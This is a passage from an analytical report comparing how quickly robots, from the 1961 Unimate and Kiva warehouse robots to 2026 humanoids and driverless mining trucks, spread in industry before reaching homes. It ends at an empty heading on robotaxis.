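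This may be part of the pattern that Tellis and colleagues found in Europe. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, also found that entertainment appliances spread faster than housework ones in the United States and Britain. Firms wash, cool and cook too, so they have reasons to buy machines for those jobs before households do, but they have less reason to buy machines that entertain people at home. Appliance lags may therefore be a better guide to when people will get a robot that does chores than to when they will get one that keeps them company.

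Other commercial machines never moved into homes in large numbers. According to figures Scott gives, American power laundries took in about $45 million from dry-cleaning in 1939, and households still send their dry-cleaning out. In 1928, more families also used a power laundry to wash their clothes than owned an electric washer. A forecaster at the time could have seen that machines did both jobs well, but would have had little basis for predicting that only washing would move into the home.

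## How long did robots take to spread through factories and warehouses?

Robots spread through industry at very different speeds in different jobs. Robot arms that repeat a fixed movement started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, and the world's factories took more than forty years to have a million in use. Wheeled robots that carry shelves around warehouses went into regular use in 2006. Amazon, which bought the company that made them, had a million robots of various kinds by 2025. Arms that pick varied products out of bins started routine work only around 2020, and people still do much of that job. An estimate of the lag between industrial and home use therefore depends on which type of robot the forecaster starts from.

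### The first arm

In 1954 the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on what he called "Programmed Article Transfer". His machine would store and repeat a series of movements, and its owner could reprogram it for a different job. Devol and his business partner Joseph Engelberger developed it into the Unimate.

Sources differ by two years on when the first Unimate robot started work. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans* says it started at General Motors five years after the patent application, which would be 1959. The Henry Ford museum owns the robot, and its *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* says the machine went into a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961 to unload a die-casting press. The earlier date probably refers to a prototype on trial. Trials don't count as industrial use, so 1961 is the better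 date, seven years after the patent application.

The robot had a narrow job. According to Assembly Magazine, the 4,000-pound arm dropped red-hot door handles and other castings into cooling liquid, and people further down the line trimmed and buffed them by hand. Each robot cost $25,000, and its maker, Unimation, had spent $5 million on development. By 1970 Unimation had sold only about 200 robots, which at the original price would have brought in roughly as much as it had spent on development. History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot* dates Unimation's first profit to 1975.

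Twenty years after the Trenton installation, American factories had about 4,700 robots, roughly a fifth of the world total. That share is uncertain because the Japanese trade association defined robots much more broadly than the American one did. Other programmable factory equipment also spread slowly. Machine tools that follow coded instructions had been on sale since the mid-1950s, but in 1983 they made up less than 5% of the machine tools in use in the United States.

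### From thousands to millions

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard figures on robot sales. Its survey with a United Nations commission put worldwide sales at 81,800 robots in 2003 (IFR/UNECE, 2004). Guerry (2020) gave 373,000 for 2019, and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reported more than 600,000 for 2025. The table adds figures for 2014 and 2024 (Müller, 2025, in *World Robotics 2025*).

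| Year | New industrial robots | Robots in use at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 81,800 | about 800,000 |
| 2014 | more than 210,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 2019 | 373,000 | about 2.7 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | more than 600,000 | about 5 million |

Annual robot sales grew by an average of about 9.5% a year from 2003 to 2025. The number of robots in use more than doubled in the last seven years of that period, so over half of the present total built up in about a tenth of the time robots have been at work.

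The right-hand column is less certain than the sales figures because nobody counts the robots that factories scrap. Statisticians instead estimate how many are in use by adding up past sales and assuming a service life. For the end of 2004, they estimated 848,000 robots in use worldwide if robots lasted 12 years, and 1.12 million if they lasted 15.

Gross and colleagues count a technology as widely used once it reaches a fifth of its peak number, which for industrial robots is 1 million. On the 12-year assumption, the total was growing by about 6% a year in 2004 and at that rate would have passed 1 million in about 2007. That is 46 years after the first installation, the same time the car took from first sale to wide use in their sample and far longer than the median of 18 years. As with the car, the date will move later as the peak rises, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

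The world total also combines countries with very different levels of adoption. In the 1980s, robots spread along similar curves in several rich countries, but the others were roughly four to eight years behind Japan. China now dominates, with 354,000 robots installed in 2025. That was about 59,000 more than in 2024 and roughly equal to the worldwide increase, so installations outside China barely changed overall. Installations rose 12% in the United States and fell 19% in Japan, and each country installed fewer than 40,000 robots.

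### Most firms still have none

Robot counts measure how heavily industry uses robots, and a few large factories can account for many of the purchases. The share of firms with at least one robot is much lower than sales figures might suggest. A US Census Bureau survey found that about 2% of American firms used robots between 2016 and 2018. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found 7% in 2018 among firms with at least ten employees, counting both industrial robots and service robots such as automatic floor cleaners. Müller, writing for IFR in 2025, still called the share of companies that use robots "rather small".

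By the one-fifth standard used for households, industrial robots hadn't reached wide adoption among firms nearly sixty years after the first Unimate. That standard is harsh, since most firms are shops, offices and restaurants that have no use for industrial robots.

Car and electronics plants still buy about half of all new robots. In Müller's figures for 2024, electronics accounted for 24% of installations, cars for 23%, metal and machinery for 16%, and food and drink for only 4%. Suppliers didn't know the buyer's industry for another 14%. Excluding those robots, the combined share of cars and electronics was 54%, down from 64% in 2022 on the same basis. Use has therefore started to broaden, though two years is a short period and purchases by carmakers and electronics firms swing with their investment plans.

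National figures follow a similar pattern. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics took 27% of China's new robots in 2025. Carmakers and the metal and machinery industry took about 22% each, after purchases by metal and machinery firms rose 44% in a year. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 38,000 new robots in the United States, of which carmakers bought 13,500. The food, metal and electronics industries bought only about 3,000 each, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026).

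The contrast is sharper relative to the number of workers. In Türkiye, carmakers have 374 robots per 10,000 workers and the rest of manufacturing has 35, according to The Express Tribune's *Industrial robots working in factories surpass 5M worldwide* (2026). Those densities and the number of robots in use imply that the car industry employs about 5% of the country's manufacturing workers but has 36% of its robots.

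Comparing densities between years is riskier. Müller put the world average at 177 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a lower average, 152, but describes it as a rise. The number of robots grew by 9% in between, so IFR has probably revised its estimate of how many people work in manufacturing. Plotting the two figures on one chart would wrongly suggest that density fell.

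### Shelves that move

The problem for online retailers, unlike carmakers, was that warehouse workers spent much of the day walking between shelves to collect a few small items for each order. Mick Mountz, who had worked at the failed online grocer Webvan, founded Kiva Systems in 2003 to bring the shelves to the workers. A low, wheeled robot drove under a free-standing set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker at the edge of the floor, who took out the item. The robot then returned the shelves to storage, often in a different spot. Kiva's engineers said this at least doubled a worker's output.

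Kiva completed its first permanent installation in the summer of 2006, three years after its founding, so going from demonstration to industrial use took at most about three years. The lag was this short because Kiva left people the hardest part of the job, which was recognising and grasping items such as a bottle of shampoo. Its robots only had to drive standard loads across a flat floor, which is much easier.

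Amazon bought Kiva, which made shelf-carrying robots, for $775 million in 2012. It was using about 15,000 of them at the end of 2014. Its robot count passed 200,000 in 2019 and 750,000 in 2023, and in July 2025 it announced that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. The later totals include other machines, such as arms that sort parcels, so they overstate the number of shelf carriers.

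Amazon's use of the robots grew very fast, but this is weaker evidence of how fast the technology spread between companies. After buying Kiva, Amazon stopped selling Kiva's system to other firms, and some former customers had to find alternatives. One of them, Quiet Logistics, developed its own robots and set up a company, Locus Robotics, to sell them. Other suppliers have since built a large market. IFR counted sales of 117,000 transport and logistics robots in 2025, a category that covers hospitals and factories as well as warehouses. It classes them as service robots, so they are not part of the 5 million industrial robots.

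### Picking varied objects

Taking one item from a mixed bin is closer to what a home robot would have to do, but it is harder to date because researchers demonstrated easier versions first. In the early 1980s, Berthold Horn and Katsushi Ikeuchi at MIT had an arm pick identical ring-shaped parts out of a jumbled pile. In 2006, Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues at Stanford reported an arm that could grasp kinds of object it had not been trained on, and they also used it to take items out of a dishwasher.

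Neither group was filling warehouse orders. Amazon tested that task publicly in May 2015, at a contest in Seattle where robots had 20 minutes to take 12 requested products from a shelf. Teams knew in advance which 25 products might appear. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of the 12, a rate of 30 an hour. The following year's winners, from Delft, reached about 100 an hour, compared with the roughly 400 a person could manage, and one attempt in six failed.

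By January 2020 a robot arm was filling real orders at a warehouse near Berlin for Obeta, an electrical supplies wholesaler. The arm ran software from Covariant, a Californian company, and handled more than 10,000 kinds of product with over 99% accuracy. Rival suppliers also had arms at customers' sites by then, so routine use may have begun a year or two earlier. The lag to industrial use was about 5 years from the Seattle contest, about 14 from the Stanford work and nearly 40 from the pile of rings. The contest best fits the definition because it was the first of these events to involve the real task.

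Even the five-year figure describes one early site, and the job was far from finished. In 2022 Amazon introduced an arm called Sparrow, which it said could handle about 65% of its product range. Vulcan, a later robot with a sense of touch, could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in Amazon's warehouses when the company unveiled it in May 2025. It was working at two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg, and people took over the items it couldn't handle. Amazon was then about to announce its millionth robot, so the size of its fleet was a very poor guide to the share of picking done by robots.

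### Fitting the building to the robot

Simple robots could do useful work partly because their owners rearranged the workplace around them. Most factory arms of the early 1980s couldn't see or feel, so if a part was slightly out of place or the wrong size, the arm carried on through its stored movements and failed. Car plants suited these machines because they made only a few body shapes and the assembly line already brought each body to the same position. Engineers added clamps and holders, called fixtures, to keep each part exactly where the program required it. They also wired switches between the robot and the machines around it so that the arm wouldn't reach into a press before the press had opened.

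They also put up fences, since a heavy arm that can't detect people can easily kill someone. Opening the gate typically cuts the power. With a fence, the robot doesn't have to predict what people nearby will do, which was far beyond the machines of the time.

Robots are rare in small firms partly because of this work. Müller reports that buyers often lack the engineering skills for what surrounds a robot, such as cameras and the design of the process. Specialist companies called system integrators supply those skills, and he describes them as quite often the bottleneck. Even if the robot itself is cheap, a workshop that makes fifty of something can't spread the cost of a fixture over hundreds of thousands of identical units, as a carmaker can.

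Kiva applied the same approach to a whole warehouse floor. Its engineers stuck a grid of square barcodes to the ground, and each robot found its position by reading them with a downward-facing camera. The shelves came in standard sizes with room underneath for a robot. Central software tracked every robot and planned the traffic. People stayed out of the area, and when Amazon's technicians later had to go in, they wore vests that signalled nearby robots to slow down or stop. Amazon didn't announce a fully autonomous mobile robot meant to move among its workers until 2022, ten years after it bought Kiva.

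Picking arms needed fewer changes to the objects themselves, but warehouses still made the task much easier for them. In a warehouse like Obeta's, conveyors bring each bin to the same spot under fixed cameras and good lighting. The warehouse's software has already identified the product in the bin, so the arm doesn't have to search for it. Managers can also keep awkward products away from the robot.

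### What a deployment shows about other buildings

A successful deployment shows that a robot works in a particular building, so a forecaster judging what it could do elsewhere has to work out which parts of the job the building made easier. Shelf-carrying robots relied on floor markers for navigation, standard shelves for lifting and a closed area for safety around people. Homes have none of these. Amazon's growth from a thousand robots to a million therefore added little evidence about how robots would perform in homes, at least where the new machines relied on the same arrangements.

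Running hundreds of thousands of robots shows that they are reliable, that the company can maintain them and that they are worth their hourly cost. A home robot would also have to meet these requirements. But this evidence comes from a known task under controlled conditions, so it cannot show that a robot would cope with stairs or a toddler, however many robots the company runs.

The picking arm at Obeta is stronger evidence, even though it was a single machine, because it had to handle variety that the building's design didn't remove. It grasped thousands of different products, and a kitchen robot would also need that skill. The remaining differences are large. Warehouse goods are mostly dry, packaged and unbreakable at low speed, whereas a kitchen has wet glasses and half-open bags of flour. A warehouse robot can also leave a difficult item for a worker a few metres away and still save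 its owner money. If a home robot leaves a quarter of the dishes, the customer who bought it to avoid that work has to finish them.

A warehouse owner can close an entire floor to people and recover the cost over millions of orders. Homeowners can sometimes adapt a home too, as they did for the dishwasher, but their families have to keep living there. Some companies are developing humanoid robots, which have roughly human proportions, partly so that they can work in places built for people. A forecaster could learn much more about homes from a robot that succeeded in an unmodified workplace than from another robot behind a fence.

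## Did home robots follow factory robots?

The best-known forecast based on factory robots came from Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, in *A Robot in Every Home* (2007). He compared the robots on car assembly lines with mainframe computers and expected home robots to spread much as personal computers had. He thought robots would become "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". He gave no date and admitted that nobody could say when, or even whether, the industry would reach critical mass.

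He did quote three dated figures from other organisations, and those we can score.

| Figure Gates quoted | Where it came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million more personal robots by 2008, on top of 2 million in 2004 | International Federation of Robotics (IFR) | About 5 million more |
| A robot in every South Korean home by 2013 | South Korean government | Missed by a very wide margin |
| A personal robot industry worth over $50 billion a year by 2025 | Japanese Robot Association | Probably missed, but the category is unclear |

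The first figure was reasonably accurate. IFR later counted roughly 7 million personal robots sold by the end of 2008, about 5 million more than the 2 million of 2004. But the forecast covered only a few years, and most of these robots were vacuum cleaners and toys that people were already buying.

The South Korean figure was more a ministry's hope than a forecast. The country had about 18 million households in 2013, so putting a robot in every one would have taken twice as many robots as the IFR expected worldwide by 2008.

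The $50 billion forecast is hard to score because it isn't clear what the Japanese Robot Association was counting. The association valued the industry at about $5 billion a year when Gates wrote. Even if all 2 million personal robots in use in 2004 had sold in a single year, they would have needed to average $2,500 each to reach that total, and a basic robot vacuum cost about $200. The association must have been counting more than personal robots. Judged on home robots alone, the forecast failed, since the market researcher IDC put worldwide sales of robot vacuums, the main kind of home robot, at about $9 billion in 2024.

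### The home robots of the 1980s

Gates thought that robotics in 2007 resembled computing 30 years earlier. Sales of home computers took off in 1982, and a fifth of American households had one by about 1992. If home robots had followed the same schedule, their sales would have taken off in 2012 and a fifth of households would have had one by about 2022. Those dates are not absurd for robot vacuums, but they are far too early for a machine that does a variety of chores.

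Computers took 18 to 23 years to go from routine use by firms to the first product sold for homes. The first Unimate robot started work in a factory in 1961, so the same lag would put the first home robot between 1979 and 1984.

Several companies started selling home robots in the early 1980s. Heath, which made electronics kits, released HERO 1 in 1982. Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari, set up Androbot, which launched Topo in 1983. The Japanese toymaker Tomy followed with Omnibot in 1984.

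None of these home robots could do housework. Omnibot could carry drinks on a tray, and its owner could record a series of movements on a cassette for it to repeat. The Unimate also repeated stored movements, but at General Motors the castings were always in the same place. In a living room, the recording was wrong as soon as someone moved a chair. HERO 1 was mainly a way to learn about robotics, and Topo took its instructions from a home computer. The market for home robots faded within a few years.

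A forecaster who applied the lag seen with computers to robots would therefore have correctly predicted the years when the first home robots appeared, but would have learned almost nothing about when households would want one.

### Floors and lawns

The first home robots to sell in large numbers did one job each. Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden machinery, launched a solar-powered robot mower in 1995. The appliance company Electrolux began selling a robot vacuum in 2001, and the American company iRobot followed with the much cheaper Roomba in 2002. IDC estimates that people bought about 20 million robot vacuums in 2024.

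Only a small share of the world's homes have a robot. If each robot lasts five years and annual sales had stayed at the 2024 level throughout, about 100 million would be in use, or fewer than one for every twenty households. Sales were lower in earlier years, so the true share is probably lower too. Most buyers live in richer countries, though, and in some of those countries the share may be close to a fifth of households.

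Gates was partly right about home robots. He expected most of them to do specific tasks rather than look like people. An illustration in his article showed robots for cleaning floors, mowing lawns, folding laundry, guarding the house, and dispensing food and medicine. Robot floor cleaners and lawn mowers are now ordinary products.

But these products owed little to factory robots. Unlike a factory arm, the first Roomba had no stored movements to follow, and it had no map. It drove until it bumped into something, then turned and carried on, while sensors underneath stopped it from falling down stairs. A robot like this never has to pick anything up. It misses some patches and cleans others twice, which is acceptable when vacuuming a carpet but wouldn't be when welding a car.

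iRobot's experience came from research and military robots. As Gates mentioned, it also made the PackBot, which soldiers used for bomb disposal in Iraq. The roughly forty years between the Unimate and the Roomba are a gap between two largely unrelated inventions, so a forecaster shouldn't add them to a list of appliance lags as if one machine had led to the other.

Robot mowers did share one idea with industry, which was to mark the space for the robot. Owners of most early models had to lay a wire around the lawn, much as Kiva's engineers stuck barcodes to warehouse floors. This works on a lawn because the edge doesn't move and the robot has little to do inside it except drive.

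### What Gates thought was missing

Gates thought robots had not spread already because each team had to write its software almost from scratch. In the 1970s, Microsoft's BASIC had let people write programs that ran on many makes of computer, and he hoped the company's new Robotics Studio would do the same for robots. He also blamed the price of parts, although it was falling quickly. Laser range finders, which robots use to measure distances, had dropped from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years.

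Both obstacles then shrank, so we can check whether they were what held home robots back. Common software arrived, though not from Microsoft. The engineer Simon Shakespeare recounts in *Robots as domestic servants* that researchers widely adopted the free Robot Operating System from a company called Willow Garage. Range finders became so cheap that vacuum cleaners costing a few hundred dollars now carry them. Yet robots that could clear a table or put away the shopping did not follow.

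A third obstacle Gates had listed was that robots struggled to make sense of their surroundings and to grasp objects of varying size, texture and fragility. He seems to have given it more weight a year later. In an interview for Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), he said he wouldn't change a thing in his article, but that cleaning an apartment was "really a tough problem". He also said no single use had made everyone feel they needed a robot, and that robots might not spread the way PCs did.

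Shakespeare emphasizes the market more. IBM and the makers of compatible computers were racing to build better machines, which created demand for Microsoft's software. In 2010 no robot makers were competing on that scale, and in his view the mechanical parts and the computing were still too expensive and immature. His explanation fits fairly well with the one about grasping, because companies had little reason to race to build a robot that couldn't do the chores.

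### Folding a towel

Folding laundry is a rough measure of progress on grasping, since researchers have returned to the task for years. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a PR2, a two-armed research robot from Willow Garage, to fold towels it had not seen before. The robot picked up a dropped towel, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, gripped them and folded the towel on a table.

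The robot succeeded in all 50 of its single-towel trials, but each took nearly 25 minutes. At that speed, a basket of ten towels would take about four hours. The robot also cost $400,000. Shakespeare says it made many mistakes, possibly meaning failed grasps along the way, but since it completed every trial, speed and price were probably the bigger problems.

He compares it with Blue, a later Berkeley robot with a reported price of $3,000, which folded a towel in about a minute. The demonstrations used different machines, so the 25-fold gain in speed is only a rough guide to how fast the field improved.

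Commercial laundries had long since automated an easier version of folding. A worker finds the edges of each towel in a crumpled heap, which is the hard part, then spreads the towel out and feeds it into a machine that folds it in seconds. The German company Sewts later built a robot to find the edges, leaving the folding to the existing machine.

The start-up FoldiMate tried to bring the older industrial approach into the home with a machine that folded clothes after the owner clipped each item in place. The company closed in 2021 without putting the machine on the market. A laundry saves money when a machine makes each worker faster, but a family gains much less if someone still has to stand and feed it. Early electric washing machines had a similar weakness, because someone had to feed the wet clothes through a wringer.

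### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots are attractive because one machine might both fold the towels and empty the dishwasher. They are also a current test of whether homes adopt robots after industry does, because a few humanoids were doing paid work before anyone delivered one to a household.

The clearest early case of a humanoid robot in industry is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO uses Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics. Digit lifts plastic containers from wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors. The companies began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for the first industrial use of a humanoid.

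Agility went public in November 2026, so unlike its private rivals, it had to publish its accounts. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives sales of $1.8 million for 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. About 63.5% of the sales went to companies or people with ties to Agility, according to *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (钛媒体, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's figures. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362, according to *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from the investment blog Nexithon Technologies.

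Agility counts more than 65,000 hours of robot operation across nine customer sites. That is about as many hours as 33 people work in a year, and the robots took several years to reach it. Each site has a small number of robots. Agility listed three at GXO in October 2026. It reports eight at the car parts maker Schaeffler, though Schaeffler has said three.

Digit had moved 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch by November 2025. 钛媒体 calculates that this is about 196 a day and estimates that one person could move as many in a single shift. If three robots shared the work throughout, each moved about 65 a day. The warehouse may not have needed them to go faster, so these figures measure how much GXO used the robots, not their top speed.

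The cost of moving each tote depends heavily on the robot's speed. Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month. If the robot works 20 hours every day, that comes to about $14 an hour, compared with Agility's estimate of $30.50 for a human worker. But if it worked at a fifth of a person's speed, it would cost 2.3 times as much per tote as the person. Neither Agility nor GXO has published how many totes a robot moves in an hour.

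GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one. GXO is nevertheless adding Digit robots at two more warehouses in early 2027. Its decision to order more after two years of using them is better evidence than a successful demonstration.

Agility's advance orders should be treated with more caution. Deutscher (2026), in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*, reports more than $300 million of them for Digit 5, which should go on general sale in late 2027. According to GeekWire, all of that comes from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting milestones. Nexithon Technologies points out that the customer also has ties to Agility.

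These robots' humanoid shape can make their work look more relevant to homes than it is. Digit carries standard containers between known points. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the next model would be the first "cooperatively safe" humanoid, meaning it could work beside people without barriers. The current model evidently needs barriers, which few families would accept at home.

### Who buys humanoids

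Most humanoids come from China, and far more ship than you would guess from Agility's figures. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot's revenue for those six months was close to 2 billion yuan. That is about $300 million, or about 1,700 times Agility's revenue.

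Nobody knows the total precisely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 19,100 for the same six months. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one Chinese industry group claims over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Another group claims over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Differences this large probably come from what each group counts as a humanoid or a shipment.

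The buyers matter more for forecasting than the total. Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses together took about 18%, or roughly 4,000 robots in six months.

Other estimates of the industrial share differ. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. But in the TechNode count, over 70% of shipments were industrial and commercial, and an HSBC analyst cited by Nexithon Technologies attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories. "Commercial" could include a robot that dances at a shop opening, which may explain part of the difference. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot,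 estimates that at most a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working.

A forecaster who counted every shipment as industrial use would therefore estimate industrial use at several times its true level. Many of these robots resemble the research computers of the 1960s more than the UNIVAC that General Electric used for payroll.

Robots can spread quickly through a factory once the first installation works. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation at one factory running, but only one to two weeks for each later copy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). A factory can have dozens of nearly identical workstations. Homes differ in their layout, furniture and belongings, so a company can't install the same setup in each one, and the robot itself has to adapt more.

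Growth is now coming from places that are somewhat more like homes. Worldwide shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the increase, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Children and strangers wander around these places, so robots that work there for long periods could provide useful evidence about safety, but less about chores, because a robot can greet visitors or perform without handling anything breakable.

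### Humanoid robots at home

Homes accounted for at most 3% of the robots in these figures, or about 700 in six months. Counterpoint gives no separate share for homes, but its other categories add up to at least 97%.

The first humanoid marketed to the general public is NEO, from the Norwegian start-up 1X, according to Journal du Net's *Robots domestiques* (2026). It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X says it took 10,000 reservations in five days, but each required only a refundable $200 deposit. The company planned to start delivering to American homes at the end of 2026. On November 3, Koetsier still described NEO as "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026).

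1X says that NEO can empty a dishwasher, tidy up and do the laundry, but for many tasks it will need an employee to guide it remotely. The company also wants to use data from these sessions to make the robot more independent. Emptying a dishwasher under remote guidance shows that NEO's body is good enough for the job, but not that its software is.

Remote help could also become expensive. At $30.50 an hour, the rate Agility uses for a warehouse worker, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 16 hours of an operator's time and leave nothing for the robot. Cheaper operators would provide more hours for the same money, but the subscription makes sense as a long-term business only if the robots soon do most of the work on their own.

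Two recent tests give an idea of how close home robots are to factory robots. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In September the American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes that were new to the robot, and the robot completed 56% of whole tasks.

| | Industry | Homes |
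|---|---|---|
| Start | Commercial contract in June 2024 (Digit at GXO) | First deliveries planned for the end of 2026 (NEO) |
| Price to buy | About $200,000 (Digit 5) | $20,000 (NEO) |
| Price to rent | About $8,500 a month | $499 a month |
| Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | About 18% | At most 3% |
| Recent test | 96% success at picking and packing car parts | 56% of whole tasks completed in unfamiliar homes |

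Comparing the two test results directly would exaggerate the difference between factory and home robots, because a household chore has many steps and one mistake can spoil the whole chore. If a robot gets each step right 96% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't recover from them, it will finish a 14-step chore 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴). The home robot could therefore have been about as reliable at each step as the one at Mercedes-Benz and still have left almost half of the family's chores unfinished.

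Figure's test also suggests that data on human behaviour helps robots in homes. The system completed 56% of the tasks with Figure's data and only 9% without it, and the improvement did not require a long record of factory work. This is one company's test of its own system, but if the result holds more widely, home robots could improve quickly even while factories are slow to adopt humanoids. Forecasters would then do better to follow success rates in unfamiliar homes than the number of robots in factories.

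If 1X keeps to its schedule, the lag from the first industrial use of a humanoid to the first home model will be about two and a half years, compared with a median of 28 to 30 years for the five appliances. But companies can shorten this lag by selling a home version before many households want it.

Wide ownership is much further off. If 10,000 American households had a humanoid at the end of 2026 and the number doubled every year, it would reach 26 million, about a fifth of households, in a little over 11 years, around the start of 2038. Refrigerators and washing machines took about twice as long to get from the first home product to a fifth of households. Doubling every year would require 1X and its competitors to make millions of robots a year by the mid-2030s. 1X is aiming for a capacity of just over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

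Some investors expect homes to eventually overtake industry in humanoid robots. Journal du Net cites a Bank of America forecast of 3 billion humanoids in 2060, 62% of them in homes and 3% in industry. At present, industry takes at least six times as many as homes do.

If humanoids follow the pattern of earlier entertainment products, robots that keep people company may reach homes before robots that do chores. The Chinese maker UBTECH has launched a separate brand for the home, which Counterpoint describes as focused on companionship, education and entertainment. A companion robot can be useful without doing chores, so if these robots sell well, household ownership of humanoids could rise sharply while people still do nearly all of their own housework.

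## How long did driverless vehicles take to reach the public?

Members of the public could first hail a car with no human driver on ordinary city streets in 2020. That was 33 years after a German van steered itself along an empty motorway, and 12 years after driverless trucks started commercial work in mines. People still can't buy such a car from any major carmaker. Waymo, the Alphabet company that opened the 2020 service, keeps its cars and sells rides in them. Robotaxis therefore count as a commercial service, and the lag to household adoption hasn't ended.

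| Year | Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A van drives itself on a German motorway | No traffic, engineers aboard |
| 1993 | Container carriers start routine work at a Rotterdam port terminal | Closed area without people |
| 1995 | Cars make long trips across the US and Europe | Real traffic, a person ready to take over |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a desert race | Nobody aboard, almost no moving obstacles |
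| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a mock city course | Nobody aboard, staged traffic |
| 2008 | Haul trucks start commercial work in mines | Private roads |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | Public streets in one area |
| Not by December 2026 | A major carmaker sells a private car that needs no supervision | |

### From the motorway to the desert

In 1987 a van developed by Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 96 km/h, using computers to pick out the lane markings in camera images. In 1995 the team's next vehicle, a Mercedes saloon, drove from Munich to Denmark and back in normal traffic, mostly on its own. That summer two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles while they worked the accelerator and brake.

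The computer steered for 98% of the distance, but the researchers had to steer the other 52 miles and stay alert for the rest. Most of the route was highway, with no pedestrians and few junctions, so the trip demonstrated lane-keeping, which is only part of driving.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, then held races for vehicles with no one inside. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best run, by Carnegie Mellon's entry, ended after 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In 19 months the best vehicles had gone from completing 5% of a course to finishing one, but DARPA had marked out the route with satellite coordinates.

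The 2007 race comes closest to a demonstration of city driving, because vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other robots and cars with professional drivers, on a disused air base in California. Public rides arrived 13 years after that race and 33 years after the 1987 van.

### Ports and mines

The driverless vehicles at Rotterdam's port carry containers between the ships' cranes and the storage stacks. The early ones found their position from a grid in the pavement, and a central computer planned their routes.

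Driverless vehicles reached mines later. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, sold the first commercial system of driverless haul trucks in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in 2026, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, placed its first driverless fleets at two mines in Western Australia in 2013, according to the company's *Milestone*.

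The research firm GlobalData tracks the number of autonomous mining trucks worldwide. S&P Global (2023) and Mining Technology reported its earlier counts, and its latest is in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*.

| Date | Driverless haul trucks | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | | |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
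| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

China accounts for about 95% of the growth in the last year, while the fleet elsewhere grew by less than 6%. The counts are approximate. The 2026 total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Australia's count fell from 975 to 927 between 2023 and 2024, which looks more like a revision than a real decline. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports more than 4,000 trucks in China at the end of 2025, which is more than GlobalData found there seven months later.

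Most mining vehicles still have drivers. Mining Technology reports an estimate that 4.2% of trucks, loaders and surface drills are autonomous, and that well over 10% of haul trucks in Australia are. Mixed fleets slow adoption. Krishnan describes a mine where Komatsu's system runs the Komatsu trucks but people still drive the Caterpillar ones, because the system can't control them. The owner could buy a second system or retrofit the trucks, but either choice adds training and safety work.

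### Robotaxis in late 2026

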